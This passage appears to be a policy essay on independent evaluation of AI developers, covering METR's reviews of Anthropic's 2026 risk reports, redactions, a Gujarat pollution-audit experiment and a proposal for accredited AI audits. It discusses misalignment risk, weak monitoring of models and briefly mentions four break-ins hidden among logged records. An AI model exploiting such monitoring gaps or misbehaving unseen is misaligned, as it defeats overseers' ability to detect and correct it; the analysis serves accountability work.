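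METR published two versions of that review. One covered the report as Anthropic first sent it, and the other anticipated the corrections Anthropic was expected to make. METR told readers to rely on the first. A developer that quietly corrects a mistake normally leaves no sign of it, but METR's method kept a public record of what Anthropic had originally argued.

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August, runs to 186 pages and rates the risk from misalignment as "low". According to a blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in one of the filters against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had nearly reached the maximum score on its best tests, so those tests couldn't measure further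 improvement.

METR published its opinion of the misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

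They also noticed that Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of the report, and that those examples made its monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is direct testimony that a redacted safety report was more reassuring than the full one. Anthropic may have cut the examples for security reasons, and nothing connects the cuts to an investor, a cloud partner or a government.

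Two more documents appeared on 5 November, after METR had seen extensive internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and found that the August report had understated the acceleration. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. METR's findings may have hastened that disclosure, though the company's lawyers had their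 own reasons to want it.

### Who decides what readers see

| | October 2026 review | November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report only | The internal report and extensive other data |
| What Anthropic could do before publication | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Redact non-public information |
| What it did | Neither, though METR made minor changes after its comments | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

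Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, but it appeared uncut. The November review was based on much better access and lost most of its evidence. METR's staff had learned few secrets in October, so there was little to remove, but in November they had seen how fast the company's research was moving and why. Under terms like these, evaluators who learn more are likely to have a smaller share of their findings published.

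Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is believable, and a safety advocate might agree with it, but the redactions also protect a commercial advantage, and the company alone applies the rule. EconoTimes reports that the redactable material falls into categories set in advance and that Anthropic decides what belongs in them. METR describes the November terms more broadly, as allowing redaction of anything non-public.

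METR did secure permission to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which makes its donors, tokens and friendships matter more than they would if the evidence were public.

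Other developers have given evaluators more freedom at least once. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies, and none of the four had a right to approve publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But METR did not design the pilot to hold accountable a company that was determined to mislead it.

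These reviews are hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic has captured METR, because within six months METR accused Anthropic of miscounting a survey, understating its own acceleration and monitoring its models poorly. METR is more like a reporter who may write any opinion about a ministry but has to leave most of the documents in the building.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A large experiment in India tested whether changing who hires and pays an auditor changes what the auditor finds. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to commission an annual environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing a customer.

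For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 factories, selected at random. For two years, the researchers assigned an auditor to each of these factories by lottery. The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, and the factory could not replace them. Technicians returned unannounced to a random sample of sites and repeated the readings, so a false figure was likely to be caught. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The remaining factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

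Under the old system the audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but the repeated readings put the true share at 59%. The false figures clustered just under the legal limit, so that a factory would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

Under the new rules, the factory was no longer the auditor's customer, and auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that actually broke the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and they became more honest only at the factories covered by the new rules. They used the same instruments in both groups, so it is hard to blame the old results on incompetence or faulty equipment.

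The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest audit because the regulator can close a factory that far exceeds the limit. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

The experiment changed assignment, pay and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat visits, because an auditor who doesn't need to please a customer can still save effort by inventing a number.

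### Would the same rules work for AI?

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and enough auditors for random assignment to weaken the ties between them. Only a handful of organisations can assess the most capable AI models, so a developer assigned METR one year would probably be assigned it again soon. Both sides would know this and still have a reason to stay on good terms.

Payment is the easiest part to copy, but perhaps the least useful for METR, which doesn't charge developers. Paying evaluators from a common pool would matter more for commercial firms such as Accenture, and would free nonprofits from depending on a few wealthy donors. New York could collect the money the same way it will fund its new AI office. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. That proposal would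 come from a company the evaluators would examine.

Gujarat's auditors also had a legal right to enter the factories and a regulator's backing. AI developers admit evaluators voluntarily. Several have pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but Anthropic still describes its own arrangement as a choice. If a lottery assigned a developer an evaluator it disliked, the developer could withdraw. A bill now before Congress would end that freedom by putting government evaluators inside the companies.

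Repeat visits are also harder to apply to AI evaluations. A technician can measure the dust from a chimney again, but METR's verdict that a report was "far from adequate" is a judgement, and a second evaluator might honestly disagree with it. Benchmarks are easier to repeat, though Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and that the software around a model can change the result.

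Random selection could be more useful for choosing the evidence than for choosing the evaluator. If a model misbehaved in 1% of a developer's records and METR drew 500 of them at random, METR would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one example, and the developer could not steer it towards the good ones. Random sampling would probably miss rare disasters, though. Suppose each of Anthropic's four break-ins had left one record among the 481 million. A random sample of a million records would have had less than a 1% chance of containing any of them. Finding them requires a search of every record, which only the developer can do at present, with the evaluator checking how well it searched.

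### A proposal for proper audits

Brundage and colleagues published the fullest plan for replacing these improvised arrangements in January 2026. They want auditors with deep access to confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims, and to judge whole companies instead of single models. An auditor would examine how a company makes decisions and protects its systems, as well as the models it uses only internally. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, because a verdict on an AI system can be out of date within days.

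The plan grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident a reader can be in the result. At the first level, the best that existed when the paper appeared, an auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, the auditor sees more, relies less on the company's claims and considers the company's risks as a whole. The paper recommends the first level for frontier developers in general and the second, soon, for the leading ones. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to conduct audits at the upper two levels, and the paper recommends research on how to do so.

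METR's October review belongs near the bottom of this scale because it used only Anthropic's own document. METR's access for the November assessment was closer to the second level, but the assessment still covered only one subject, and Anthropic still controlled how much of the evidence appeared.

The independence rules would address most of the weaknesses in today's arrangements. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, which would have exposed OpenAI's sponsorship of FrontierMath from the start. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they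 audit.

To enforce all this, the plan proposes an auditor of auditors modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's accountants, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. The proposed body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but it would be of little use while no law requires an audit, because a developer could hire an unaccredited auditor or none at all. The paper suggests that government buyers and insurers could create the demand for accredited audits.

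Some of the plan's contributors would benefit from it, including employees of two evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, and of a company that arranges insurance for AI. Listed contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim, and few other people seem likely to know enough to write such a plan.

Cost is a real objection for smaller developers but a weak one for the largest. A team of 100 auditors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about what Anthropic took in every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026. The main constraint is the shortage of qualified auditors. A hundred would be about three times METR's entire staff, and training them quickly could produce the box-ticking that the paper warns against.

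Outside audits also create security risks that are hard to address. Every auditor with access to a model's weights or training methods is another person who could take a bribe or have a laptop stolen, and an auditor who works for several developers could leak one's secrets to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality. They also suggest having an AI system summarise what the auditors may not see directly. If the developer supplied that system, the auditors would be relying on the company's own product for an account of what the company had withheld.
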